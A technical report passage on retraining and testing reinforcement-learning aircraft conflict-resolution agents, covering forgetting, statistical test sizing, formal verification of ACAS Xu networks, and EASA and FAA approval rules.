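**A learned correction.** Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept a complete collision avoidance policy fixed and trained a network to adjust it. They had calculated the fixed policy for two aircraft at the same altitude. With several intruders, it values each possible turn by its worst result against any single intruder, then picks the turn with the best of these values. The corrected value of action a in state s is

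Q(s, a) = (1 − w) Q_fixed(s, a) + w δ(s, a)

where δ is the output of the correction network and w is its share. Training follows the Q-update from the first section, with this combined value in place of Q, but changes only the weights of δ.

The team simulated aircraft flying freely between random points in a square of airspace 10 kilometres wide. These are the near mid-air collisions per 1,000 flight hours, here meaning that two aircraft came within 150 metres:

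| Take-offs per square kilometre per hour | No avoidance | Fixed policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

In the densest traffic, the fixed policy was worse than no avoidance. Its aircraft flew 7.7 times the direct distance, and each detour brought them near more intruders. With the correction, they flew 1.6 times the direct distance. The correction also helped in the thinnest traffic, where more than half of the encounters involved only two aircraft, so it does not seem to have damaged the fixed policy's existing skill.

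Even when the original policy is fixed, a large correction can reverse any of its decisions. Developers could prevent this in clear-cut cases by limiting δ to between −B and B. The correction then cannot overturn the fixed policy's choice if that policy values it above every alternative by more than 2wB / (1 − w). With w = 0.2 and B = 10, the decision cannot change if the gap is more than 5. A tighter limit protects more old decisions but leaves less room to fix bad ones.

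Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer trained their correction once and did not update it for a second kind of traffic. A correction network trained on one geometry after another could forget the earlier ones, as any other network could, but developers could always return to the fixed policy by setting w to zero.

The review describes a 2019 method by Wang and colleagues that tries several agents in turn to leave fewer conflicts unresolved. One agent proposes a solution, and a program projects the flight paths to check whether any conflict remains. If one does, the next agent tries, until a solution passes or no agents are left. The review gives no figure for the improvement, but it reports that the method generates a solution in less than 0.2 seconds, so trying five agents would take only about a second.

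Keeping earlier versions of the agent in the list could also preserve old skills. In the earlier example, the old version failed in 0.1% of head-on conflicts and the new one in 2.1%, while in merges the old version failed in 9% and the new one in 0.5%. If the projection is always right, the pair fails only where both versions fail, which is at most 0.1% of head-on conflicts and 0.5% of merges.

The method's main weakness is the projection. If the program tries the new version first and the projection misses a tenth of the new version's head-on failures, at least 0.21% of head-on conflicts will go unresolved, twice the old rate. A strong wind or an unexpected turn could make the projection wrong for every agent in the list. Developers must also maintain and test several policies.

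### Forgetting under safety limits

An agent can remember how to do a task but forget how to do it safely. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, studied this with two simulated running robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots earned rewards for distance and had to stay below a speed limit. Every million steps, they lost or regained their front or back legs, for 8 million steps in all.

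The team compared three methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each update to keep expected violations below a limit, but has no protection against forgetting. PPO with EWC protects important weights but ignores the speed limit. The team's own combination, Safe EWC, adds the limit to PPO with EWC by subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. These are the results for the undamaged half-cheetah:

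| Method | Safety cost | Reward lost by the time the task returned | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 787 | 47% | 2,034 |
| PPO with EWC | 25,044 | 26% | 4,690 |
| Safe EWC | 680 | 20% | 2,693 |

Safe EWC was as safe as CPO here and forgot less, but it still lost 62% of its reward when the half-cheetah returned to running without its back leg. With the ant, both EWC methods often did better when they returned to a task than when they had left it, partly because they had learned so slowly the first time.

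Speed limits are a forgiving test, because a robot that has forgotten how to run will not break them. An aircraft agent that does nothing leaves the conflict unresolved. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, added a task in which safety and success conflict more directly. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. It trained for 2 million steps on each task and then went through the sequence again:

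| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| PPO with a self-adjusting penalty | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

No method did well on task success, safety and retention together. Safe EWC rarely tipped the mug but completed only 14% of its tasks, so it had little to forget. Safety costs varied so much between runs that the differences among the least safe methods mean little. For plain PPO, the standard deviation of the cost was more than twice the average.

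The team's second proposal, Cost-Fisher EWC, divides each sample's contribution to a weight's importance by one plus the safety cost, so the weights behind unsafe actions are freer to change. This lets an agent forget unsafe behaviour but does not teach it what to do instead, and the method's safety costs stayed close to those of ordinary EWC on all three robots.

CPO's violations jumped when training switched from the tap task to the button task, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the button task returned. Developers of an aircraft agent should therefore measure separation in every old geometry after an update, even if the update didn't involve the separation rule.

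The studies count violations during training, which matters for a robot that learns while it operates. When an agent is retrained offline in a simulator, a loss of separation harms nobody, so the agent's behaviour after training matters more.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the safety cost to the training error instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO with EWC to the last reported digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the error does not change the gradient. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak.

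Experience replay led to little forgetting with the half-cheetah, but its reward was the lowest, at less than a quarter of plain PPO's. With the ant and the arm, it ran out of memory on a computer with 256 gigabytes. This was probably due to the implementation, since 8 million ant states of 105 numbers each take only about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

### How far regenerated scenarios can go

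These results suggest that agents forget because old cases are missing from training, and a developer with a simulator can generate those cases again. Retraining aircraft agents offline on old and new scenarios together should therefore avoid most of the forgetting. The game and parking experiments both support this, but neither shows that retention would be good enough for aviation. Nolle and colleagues tested the parking agents on 30 episodes at a time, in at most five runs. Even with no failures in all 150 episodes, the true failure rate could be 2%, which is 20 times the head-on failure rate before the update in the earlier example.

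The computing time is manageable. At the speed of Pepper and colleagues' simulator, one pass through 20 geometries with 10,000 ten-minute variants each would take 667 hours, or less than 7 hours on 100 computers. Training may need many times more episodes than that, but developers can also use CLEAR's equal mix of new and replayed experience, which keeps the total computation at twice that of the new training, however many old geometries there are. With 20 old geometries, however, each would make up only 2.5% of a batch, and Rolnick and colleagues tested far fewer tasks.

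When the archive of past training traffic has gaps, developers can regenerate only the geometries they know about, and an agent may have useful skills that nobody listed, such as handling two slow aircraft that climb together. A new version of the simulator can also produce different traffic from the same settings, so developers should archive the simulator itself along with the scenario generator, random seeds and reward function. Training the new agent to copy the old agent's answers on a broad random sample of traffic can protect some of the unlisted skills, because developers don't have to identify a skill to preserve it.

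Conflicting rewards can make retraining fail even when all earlier experience is stored. Rolnick and colleagues distinguish forgetting from interference, in which the tasks themselves are incompatible, such as learning to drive on both the left and the right side of the road. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) addresses tasks that share the same states but need different behaviour, which earlier methods typically left out.

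Suppose a new procedure asks for a left turn in a conflict where the old one asked for a right turn, and the agent's inputs are identical in both. In the old scenarios, a right turn earns 80 points and a left turn 50. In the new ones, they earn 40 and 90:

| Share of old scenarios | Average for a right turn | Average for a left turn | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 50 | Turn right |
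| 75% | 70 | 60 | Turn right |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | Turn left |
| 0% | 40 | 90 | Turn left |

The mix of old and new scenarios determines which procedure the agent follows everywhere, and the agent cannot learn both from any mix. If both procedures remain in use, such as in different sectors, developers can add an input that identifies which one applies. If the new procedure replaces the old one, they should remove the old scenarios from the archive or rescore them under the new reward, because replaying them unchanged would train the agent to break the current rule.

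## Testing the retrained agent before use

Training on old and new scenarios together should preserve most of an agent's skills, but developers have to test each new version to find out whether it did. The tests need to be much larger than those in many research papers, because an agent that fails in one conflict in 1,000 has a 90% chance of completing a 100-episode test without failing.

### Five tests in order of cost

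If developers run the quickest tests first, a bad version fails before it has used up much of anybody's time.

| Test | Source of the encounters | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | A fixed set of old scenarios | The return of a known failure |
| Held-out variants | Recordings of the new geometry kept out of training | Memorised training cases |
| Random draws | An encounter model fitted to recorded traffic | The failure rate in typical traffic |
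| Search for failures | A program that looks for harmful disturbances | Failures too rare for random draws |
| Controller trials | Simulated traffic with controllers at work | Manoeuvres that are safe but impractical |

The regression suite should contain every failure that developers have fixed, along with routine cases from each geometry. At the speed of Pepper and colleagues' simulator, 2,000 ten-minute scenarios take less than seven hours on one computer. Any failure should delay the release until somebody has explained it. When a procedure changes, developers must rescore both the suite and the training archive.

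Testing on held-out variants shows whether the agent's new skill generalizes. Suppose the agent resolves 99.5% of the merges it trained on but only 92% of merges from other recordings. Training on more recordings might close that gap, but training on more variants of the same recording probably would not.

The search for failures, for example by the adaptive stress testing described earlier, comes fourth because somebody has to review each failure it finds. The number of failures found does not show how often the agent fails, because the program deliberately looks for them.

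Controllers test the agent last because their time is scarce. They can handle the same simulated traffic with the old and new versions, without knowing which is which, while researchers record their overrides and workload. Such trials can expose an agent that keeps aircraft apart but gives far too many instructions, but they are too small to establish a failure rate. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that two major flight tests of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, included 279 scripted encounters. Even if the system had succeeded in all 279, its true failure rate could still have been about 1%.

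### What to measure

A loss-of-separation rate needs a fixed denominator. Suppose an agent loses separation in 2 of 100 conflicts. If the retrained version causes another 100 conflicts and resolves them all, its rate per conflict halves, even though it has made the traffic worse. Counting losses per flight hour, or per encounter in a fixed test set, avoids this error.

Near mid-air collisions show how severe the failures are. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision below 10%. Developers should count near mid-air collisions separately from the time spent in loss of separation, because the count can rise while that time falls, as happened with Aziz and Wei's deeper network.

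The risk ratio compares flights with and without the system:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

The risk ratio is the estimated number of collisions with a system divided by the number without it, so lower is better. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice, which gives risk ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016. Some studies invert the ratio. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) divides estimated collisions without intervention by those with it, so higher is better.

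*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of pilots who avoid each other by sight, splits the ratio into two parts. Unresolved cases would have happened anyway, and induced cases happen only because somebody manoeuvred. Suppose that 100,000 encounters contain 1,000 near mid-air collisions if nobody acts, and two versions of an agent produce these results:

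| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved near mid-air collisions | 95 | 60 |
| Induced near mid-air collisions | 5 | 40 |
| Risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ratios are equal, but version B steers 40 pairs of aircraft into danger that they would otherwise have avoided. Comparing the versions with no action also makes both look better than they should, because in real traffic a controller would have acted. The previous version of the agent is a stricter baseline.

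Developers should also count new conflicts that the agent causes, even if it resolves them later. According to the *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution*, controllers follow the principle that a resolution should not create new conflicts. The 10-degree right turn in this report's first example would count, because it led to a second conflict with a parallel aircraft.

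Extra distance flown is the actual path length minus the planned length. Leaving the route at 10 degrees and returning at the same angle adds 0.6 miles to a 40-mile stretch, and using 30 degrees instead adds 6.2 miles. Without this measure, an agent could look safer just because it sends aircraft on long detours.

### Drawing encounters from recorded traffic

Katz and colleagues describe how engineers build an encounter model. They search radar tracks for aircraft that came close to each other, extract variables such as altitude and speed, and fit a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution must preserve links between the variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Engineers often store it in two Bayesian networks, which represent how the variables depend on each other. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other generates the changes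 from each time step to the next.

These models have long been used in collision avoidance. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a standard set of encounters drawn from a model of nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. But the models can't be used unchanged to test a conflict-resolution agent, because collision avoidance systems are most active in the last minute before a collision and the agent has to act several minutes earlier. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger collision avoidance may not be suitable for testing a system that tries to keep aircraft well clear of each other.

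Most of these models also generate only two aircraft, so they would leave out the parallel aircraft in the first example. Some of them, like the recordings they were built from, include the effects of controllers' instructions. This is realistic for a system that works alongside controllers, but an agent that takes over part of their job would be tested on some conflicts that controllers had already resolved.

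A model fitted to old traffic will also rarely produce the new geometry. If the merge comes up once in 50,000 encounters, a test with 100,000 encounters will contain about two merges. Developers can instead test the agent on a separate sample of each geometry, multiply each failure rate by that geometry's share of traffic, and add the results to get the overall failure rate.

### How many encounters are enough

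Suppose the agent resolves all n encounters in a test. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 hours on one computer at the speed of Pepper and colleagues' simulator. If failures occur, the test has to be larger:

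| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

Developers must choose the number of test encounters before testing begins. If they keep adding encounters until the agent passes, it has several chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

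A large test can still contain few cases of one kind. If climbing intruders make up 2% of 100,000 encounters, only 2,000 encounters include one. Even if the agent resolves all 2,000, the test shows only that its failure rate for climbing intruders is below 0.15%, which is 15 times the target. Showing that the agent meets the target would take 1.5 million encounters with ordinary draws, but only 30,000 if developers generate climbing intruders directly.

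The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose developers take 300 recordings and make 100 variants of each. If variants of the same recording nearly always succeed or fail together, the 30,000 encounters provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. The upper limit is then about 1% instead of 0.01%.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that ordinary draws hardly ever produce them. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The estimated failure rate is

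(1/n) × Σ wᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is the probability of that encounter in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the intruder makes a sudden late turn, and that the agent fails in a fifth of these cases and in no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. Developers draw 10,000 encounters, half of them with late turns:

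| | Late turn | No late turn |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real traffic | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 0.00002, which is correct. Its standard error is 3% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with ordinary draws would require about 56 million encounters. Pepper and colleagues' simulator would take 21 years to run them, compared with 33 hours for the 10,000 used here.

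The estimate can be badly wrong if developers misjudge which encounters are dangerous. A single failure in an encounter without a late turn has a weight of 2 and would raise the estimate elevenfold. If such failures exist but none appears among the 5,000 draws, the estimate will look precise but be much too low. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds so that developers don't have to guess which cases are dangerous.

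### Comparing two versions on the same encounters

The fairest comparison gives the old and the new version identical encounters, with the same wind, pilot delays and random seeds. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 100,000 encounters and the new one in 48:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 99,920 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 32 | 18 |

The totals suggest that almost nothing has changed, but the update fixed 32 failures and introduced 30.

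McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 62 encounters in which the versions differ. If both versions were equally reliable, each of these encounters would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure. A split at least as uneven as 32 to 30 would then occur 90% of the time, so the test gives no reason to think the new version is better. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would occur only about 3% of the time.

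The test also does not rule out that the new version is worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 17 fewer failures per 100,000 encounters to 13 more. With a separate random sample for each version, the interval would be wider, from 21 fewer to 17 more. Developers should decide before the test how large an increase they would accept, and release the update only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

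The test also weights all failures equally, although the new ones may be more dangerous than those the update fixed. All 30 new failures might involve a slow climbing intruder, which would suggest a single cause that could be common in some sectors. Someone should replay each new failure with both versions, find the first decision on which they differ, and add the case to the regression suite. This would take a few days at most for 30 cases.

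### Errors that build up over repeated updates

A test that rarely passes a harmful update can still pass one if developers use it often enough. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 12 harmful updates passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If only a quarter of the 12 updates are harmful, the chance falls to 14%.

The test can be made stricter without doubling the number of encounters. To keep the chance that at least one of 12 harmful updates passes at 5%, each one must have no more than a 0.43% chance of passing. In a test that allows no failures, this raises the number of encounters from 30,000 to about 55,000.

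Small losses can also add up when every version truly passes its test. If developers accept any update that raises the head-on failure rate by no more than 10% over the previous version, twelve 10% increases would take the rate from 0.10% to 0.31%. Developers could prevent this by also comparing each version with the original. With a fixed limit of 0.12%, they would reject the second increase, which brings the rate to 0.121%.

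Reusing the same test encounters causes a different error. Suppose developers train 20 candidates that all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on the same 10,000 encounters. The average candidate fails ten times. If their failures are unrelated, the best one will typically fail about five times, so its measured failure rate will be about half its true rate. Developers who then adjust the training and test again on the same encounters will gradually fit the agent to those encounters.

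A new random seed produces a new set of encounters from a model, so developers can choose among candidates on one set and test the winner once on another. Held-out recordings of a rare geometry are much harder to replace, so developers should save some for the final test of each release. The regression suite has to stay the same across versions, which makes it useful for catching old failures but unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

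### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including those that tests missed. Much of the research on neural networks uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best turn for each situation and stored the results in a table. Perotto, in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, counts 472,024,800 situations in the horizontal table alone. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced horizontal table needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the table.

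A typical property says that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must command a turn. To prove it, a program called a verifier calculates limits on the network's output over all such inputs at once. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, which turns right by

5 + 10 max(0, x) − 10 max(0, x − 0.2) degrees

Suppose the property is that the agent always turns right. The second term lies between 0 and 10 and the third subtracts between 0 and 8, so the turn is at least 5 + 0 − 8 = −3 degrees. This limit is too low to prove the property because it combines the smallest second term with the largest third term, which occur at different values of x. The verifier then splits the range of x in two. For x up to 0.5, the turn is at least 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 degrees. For x above 0.5, it is at least 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 degrees. Both limits are positive, so the property holds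 over the whole range.

Real verifiers use tighter limits and many more splits, and have become fast. In the original ACAS Xu study, some checks took days and others never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of 13 tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu checks within 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

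Verifiers make mistakes too. On the same checks, an early prototype gave 46 wrong answers, and two other tools gave three and one. The overall winner made no errors on ACAS Xu but one on a set of problems designed to catch faulty verifiers. Some verifiers can produce a proof for a separate program to check, which is a good safeguard, though *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that such proofs tend to be extremely large. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which an aircraft's onboard computer does not perform.

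The ACAS Xu networks are also small, with five inputs and 300 neurons each. On a harder set of image networks in the competition, the best tool settled 38 of 60 checks. Pham and colleagues' conflict-resolution agent has 73 inputs. Developers would also have to specify exact properties for traffic with up to 15 aircraft.

A yes-or-no answer may also be stricter than necessary. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. A probability is closer to how aviation states its safety targets, but the result depends on the assumed distribution of encounters, as in simulation.

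### From one decision to a whole encounter

A proof about a single decision does not show that the aircraft will stay apart, because the network gives a new command every second and a series of reasonable commands can still end in a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full sequence by working backwards from every possible near mid-air collision to check whether the aircraft could have reached it from a safe distance. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network.

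Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight, and still found near mid-air collisions within a minute of computing. They then confirmed these in the original system without rounding. In one, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. This is an induced near mid-air collision, and Bak and Tran point out that such cases can go unnoticed when the risk ratio is good.

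They also ran 100 batches of random simulations, each with 1.5 million runs, as in an earlier study of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 near mid-air collisions. With a changing altitude difference, all 100 batches together produced only about 7, so a single batch would most likely have produced none. The own aircraft never flew faster than 203 knots in those few cases, but the backward analysis found a near mid-air collision in which it flew at 571 knots.

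Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the own aircraft flies at about 590 to 710 knots, the top of a range that starts at 60, and the intruder flies at any speed up to about 710 knots. That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They also proved the system safe at one pair of fixed low speeds, about 118 knots for the own aircraft and 110 for the intruder. Both proofs apply to the system with rounded inputs, so they hold in flight only if the aircraft uses the same rounding.

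Christensen and colleagues use another method to guarantee correct commands at every point of a grid of situations. They run a network on each point, compare its commands with the original table, and store the correct command wherever the network is wrong. Their best networks matched the table on at least 97% of the points, so the list of corrections was short. The guarantee does not cover situations between the grid points.

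A conflict-resolution agent trained by reinforcement learning has no table of correct answers to check against. Exhaustive testing is also impractical, because a grid of only ten values for each of 73 inputs would have 10⁷³ points. Formal verification is more realistic for small parts of the job, such as proving that the agent never turns towards a single intruder in a clearly defined head-on conflict.

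### Whether a proof survives retraining

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. Suppose retraining changes the 5 in the tiny network above to 2. The network still always turns right, but the two limits fall from 2 degrees to −1, so the old proof fails. If the verifier splits each half again, the limits rise to 1.5 degrees, which proves the property. If retraining instead changes the 5 to −1, the network turns left when x is 0, so the property is false. Developers can't tell these cases apart without running the verifier again.

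Verifying the retrained network can be faster if it starts from the splits that worked for the old one, as in the example, where the halves were split again. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) test this method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. On ACAS Xu networks, it was on average 3.8 times as fast as starting from scratch. The method depends on the two networks being similar, and they tested it on updates such as rounding the weights to save memory. Retraining on a new conflict geometry may change the weights far more.

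Other ways of reusing proofs have saved less time. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied the reuse of intermediate results between checks on image networks. They found that reuse was very unlikely to help in some cases, and their improved version was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results between different checks on the same network, which would not help after retraining.

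Developers can also try to preserve a proven property during training. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, trained 42 networks on ACAS Xu data that provably commanded a turn when the intruder was directly ahead and approaching. They then retrained the networks on situations in which the correct answer was not to turn:

| Retraining method | Networks that kept the property | Average accuracy |
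|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 of 42 | 89.3% |
| With 5 added samples from the property's region | 41 of 42 | 89.5% |
| With 20% of the original data | 42 of 42 | 90.8% |
| Certified continual learning | 42 of 42 | 89.4% |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points from 89.6%, but five networks lost a proven safety property. Certified continual learning adds the same five samples and penalises changes that would break the proof. If the property still fails, the method adjusts the network until the proof works again, which was necessary for one of the 42.

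This protects only what the proofs cover. In another experiment, Pham and Sun trained a network on handwritten digits, two digits at a time. All 25 properties proved after the first stage still held after four rounds of retraining, but accuracy on the unprotected digits 2 to 7 fell to zero. When they also kept 20% of the old data, accuracy was at least 75% on every digit. Developers of an aircraft agent would similarly need replay or regenerated scenarios for the many skills that nobody has expressed as provable properties.

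### What simulation cannot show

More simulated encounters reduce the statistical error but not the errors in the simulator. If simulated aircraft descend too fast, all 30,000 encounters will contain that error. The 3/n rule therefore applies only to the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate in real traffic could be higher or lower.

People may also behave in ways that the simulator leaves out. In 2002, TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions to one of two converging aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Its pilots followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues say that behaviour outside TCAS's design assumptions was a factor in the accident. A test of a conflict-resolution agent should include pilots who respond late, refuse an instruction or follow a different one, but developers can only include the reactions they think of.

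Flight experience cannot show before release that a retrained agent is safe enough. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transport aircraft have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a new system is at least that safe would take nearly 2 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's jet traffic. Real operations can still expose faulty assumptions much sooner. ACAS Xa had already been through extensive simulation and scripted flights, but a nine-month evaluation by airline pilots flying across the United States still led to changes in its alerts and in how it tracks other aircraft.

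## Getting an update approved

An aviation authority must accept a retrained agent's test results before the agent can enter service. As of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has final rules written for conflict-resolution agents trained by reinforcement learning. Under the closest guidance, each new set of weights counts as a version that needs its own evidence.

### What an approval covers

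An approval would cover the agent's weights, the software and hardware that run them, the agent's task, and its operational design domain. Retraining may change only the weights, but most of the test evidence is about how the agent behaved with the old ones.

Engineers can often show that a change to conventional software does not affect the rest of the program. If one written rule handles head-on conflicts and another handles merges, an engineer can edit the merging rule and trace which requirements depend on it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that engineers cannot do this with a neural network, because they cannot trace its thousands of weights to individual requirements. The two-weight agent described earlier had this problem, since training it on merges also removed its head-on turn.

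Authorities expect more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Aircraft designers give each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. An agent that recommends a turn to a controller would probably be Level 1, assistance to humans. Level 2 covers people and AI systems that work as a team. An agent that issues the turn itself, and that the controller can only override, would probably be Level 3, advanced automation.

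### European law in force and in draft

The binding European law for an agent in a control centre is Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which applies to air traffic providers whether or not they use AI. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024) summarises what the regulation requires when a provider changes its hardware, software, procedures or personnel. The provider must manage the change under set procedures, an air traffic service provider must also assess the change's safety, and the competent authority must approve the complete change. Retraining changes the agent's software by giving it new weights, so a retrained agent would have to go through this process.

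EASA wrote the concept paper as guidance to show applicants what it is likely to expect. The paper can still become binding in a single project through special conditions, which are requirements for one product where the general rules don't fit. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

Issue 2 covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so it excludes online learning. It also omits most guidance on reinforcement learning. Its training guidance covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without such answers. Only the objectives on safety assessment, security and ethics apply to every kind of learning.

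The paper is still useful for thinking about updates, because it sorts changes to an approved model and lists which of 55 objectives apply again after each one. For the rest, developers can reuse evidence from the previous approval:

| Change to an approved model | Objectives for which old evidence can count |
|---|---|
| Use at another location | 12 of 55 |
| Use for a different function | 0 of 55 |
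| New version of the training software | 17 of 55 |
| New computer to run the model | 30 of 55 |

One of EASA's examples for the first row is a conflict-resolution system that one control centre already uses and another wants to install. The system does the same job at both centres, but its developers would still have to collect data for the new conditions and show again how well the model performs on unseen inputs.

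None of the four rows describes retraining on a new conflict geometry. The closest match in the paper is transfer learning, in which developers train an existing model further for a new or adapted task. All the learning and implementation objectives then apply again, as do nearly all the data objectives. Developers can take some credit for their earlier work explaining the original model, but they have to extend that work to the new one. By this standard, a retrained agent would need almost as much evidence as a new one.

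EASA began turning its guidance into rules in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and the same two kinds of learning as Issue 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal does not permit online learning "in certified environments". Developers would train offline, introduce each update through a controlled, documented process, and then monitor the system in service.

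The proposal has no legal force yet. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each branch of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list Regulation 2017/373 among the affected regulations, so the process for changing an air traffic system may change.

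On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 3, for ten weeks of comments. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). This brings EASA's guidance much closer to covering conflict-resolution agents. But the announcement does not mention retraining or online learning. Guidance on reinforcement learning does not imply permission for either, because an agent can learn by reinforcement in a simulator and then stay unchanged in service.

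### The FAA's position

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, a frozen model that stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation through online learning. Under its AI roadmap, a designer may collect data while the system is in service, train on it and deploy an updated version, but each new version must go through safety assurance.

The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update a model. It wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions, but the roadmap does not specify any. A proportional strategy could require fewer tests for a small change than for a large one. Developers of neural networks would first have to show that the change was small. The number of weights that changed is a poor measure of this, because a small shift in the weights can reverse a manoeuvre.

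Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI before it operates, so developers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, such as rules requiring active monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 the agency gave this work a low priority and expected it to stay in early research for more than three years.

The roadmap is a strategy and does not bind applicants. It scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo for late 2024, and position papers on specific uses for early 2026. It gave no date for formal advisory circulars. A search in late 2026 found no later FAA policy on retrained models.

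In the meantime, the FAA works case by case, through issue papers that record how an applicant will show compliance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes an example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to recommend cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance at design assurance level D, the second lowest.

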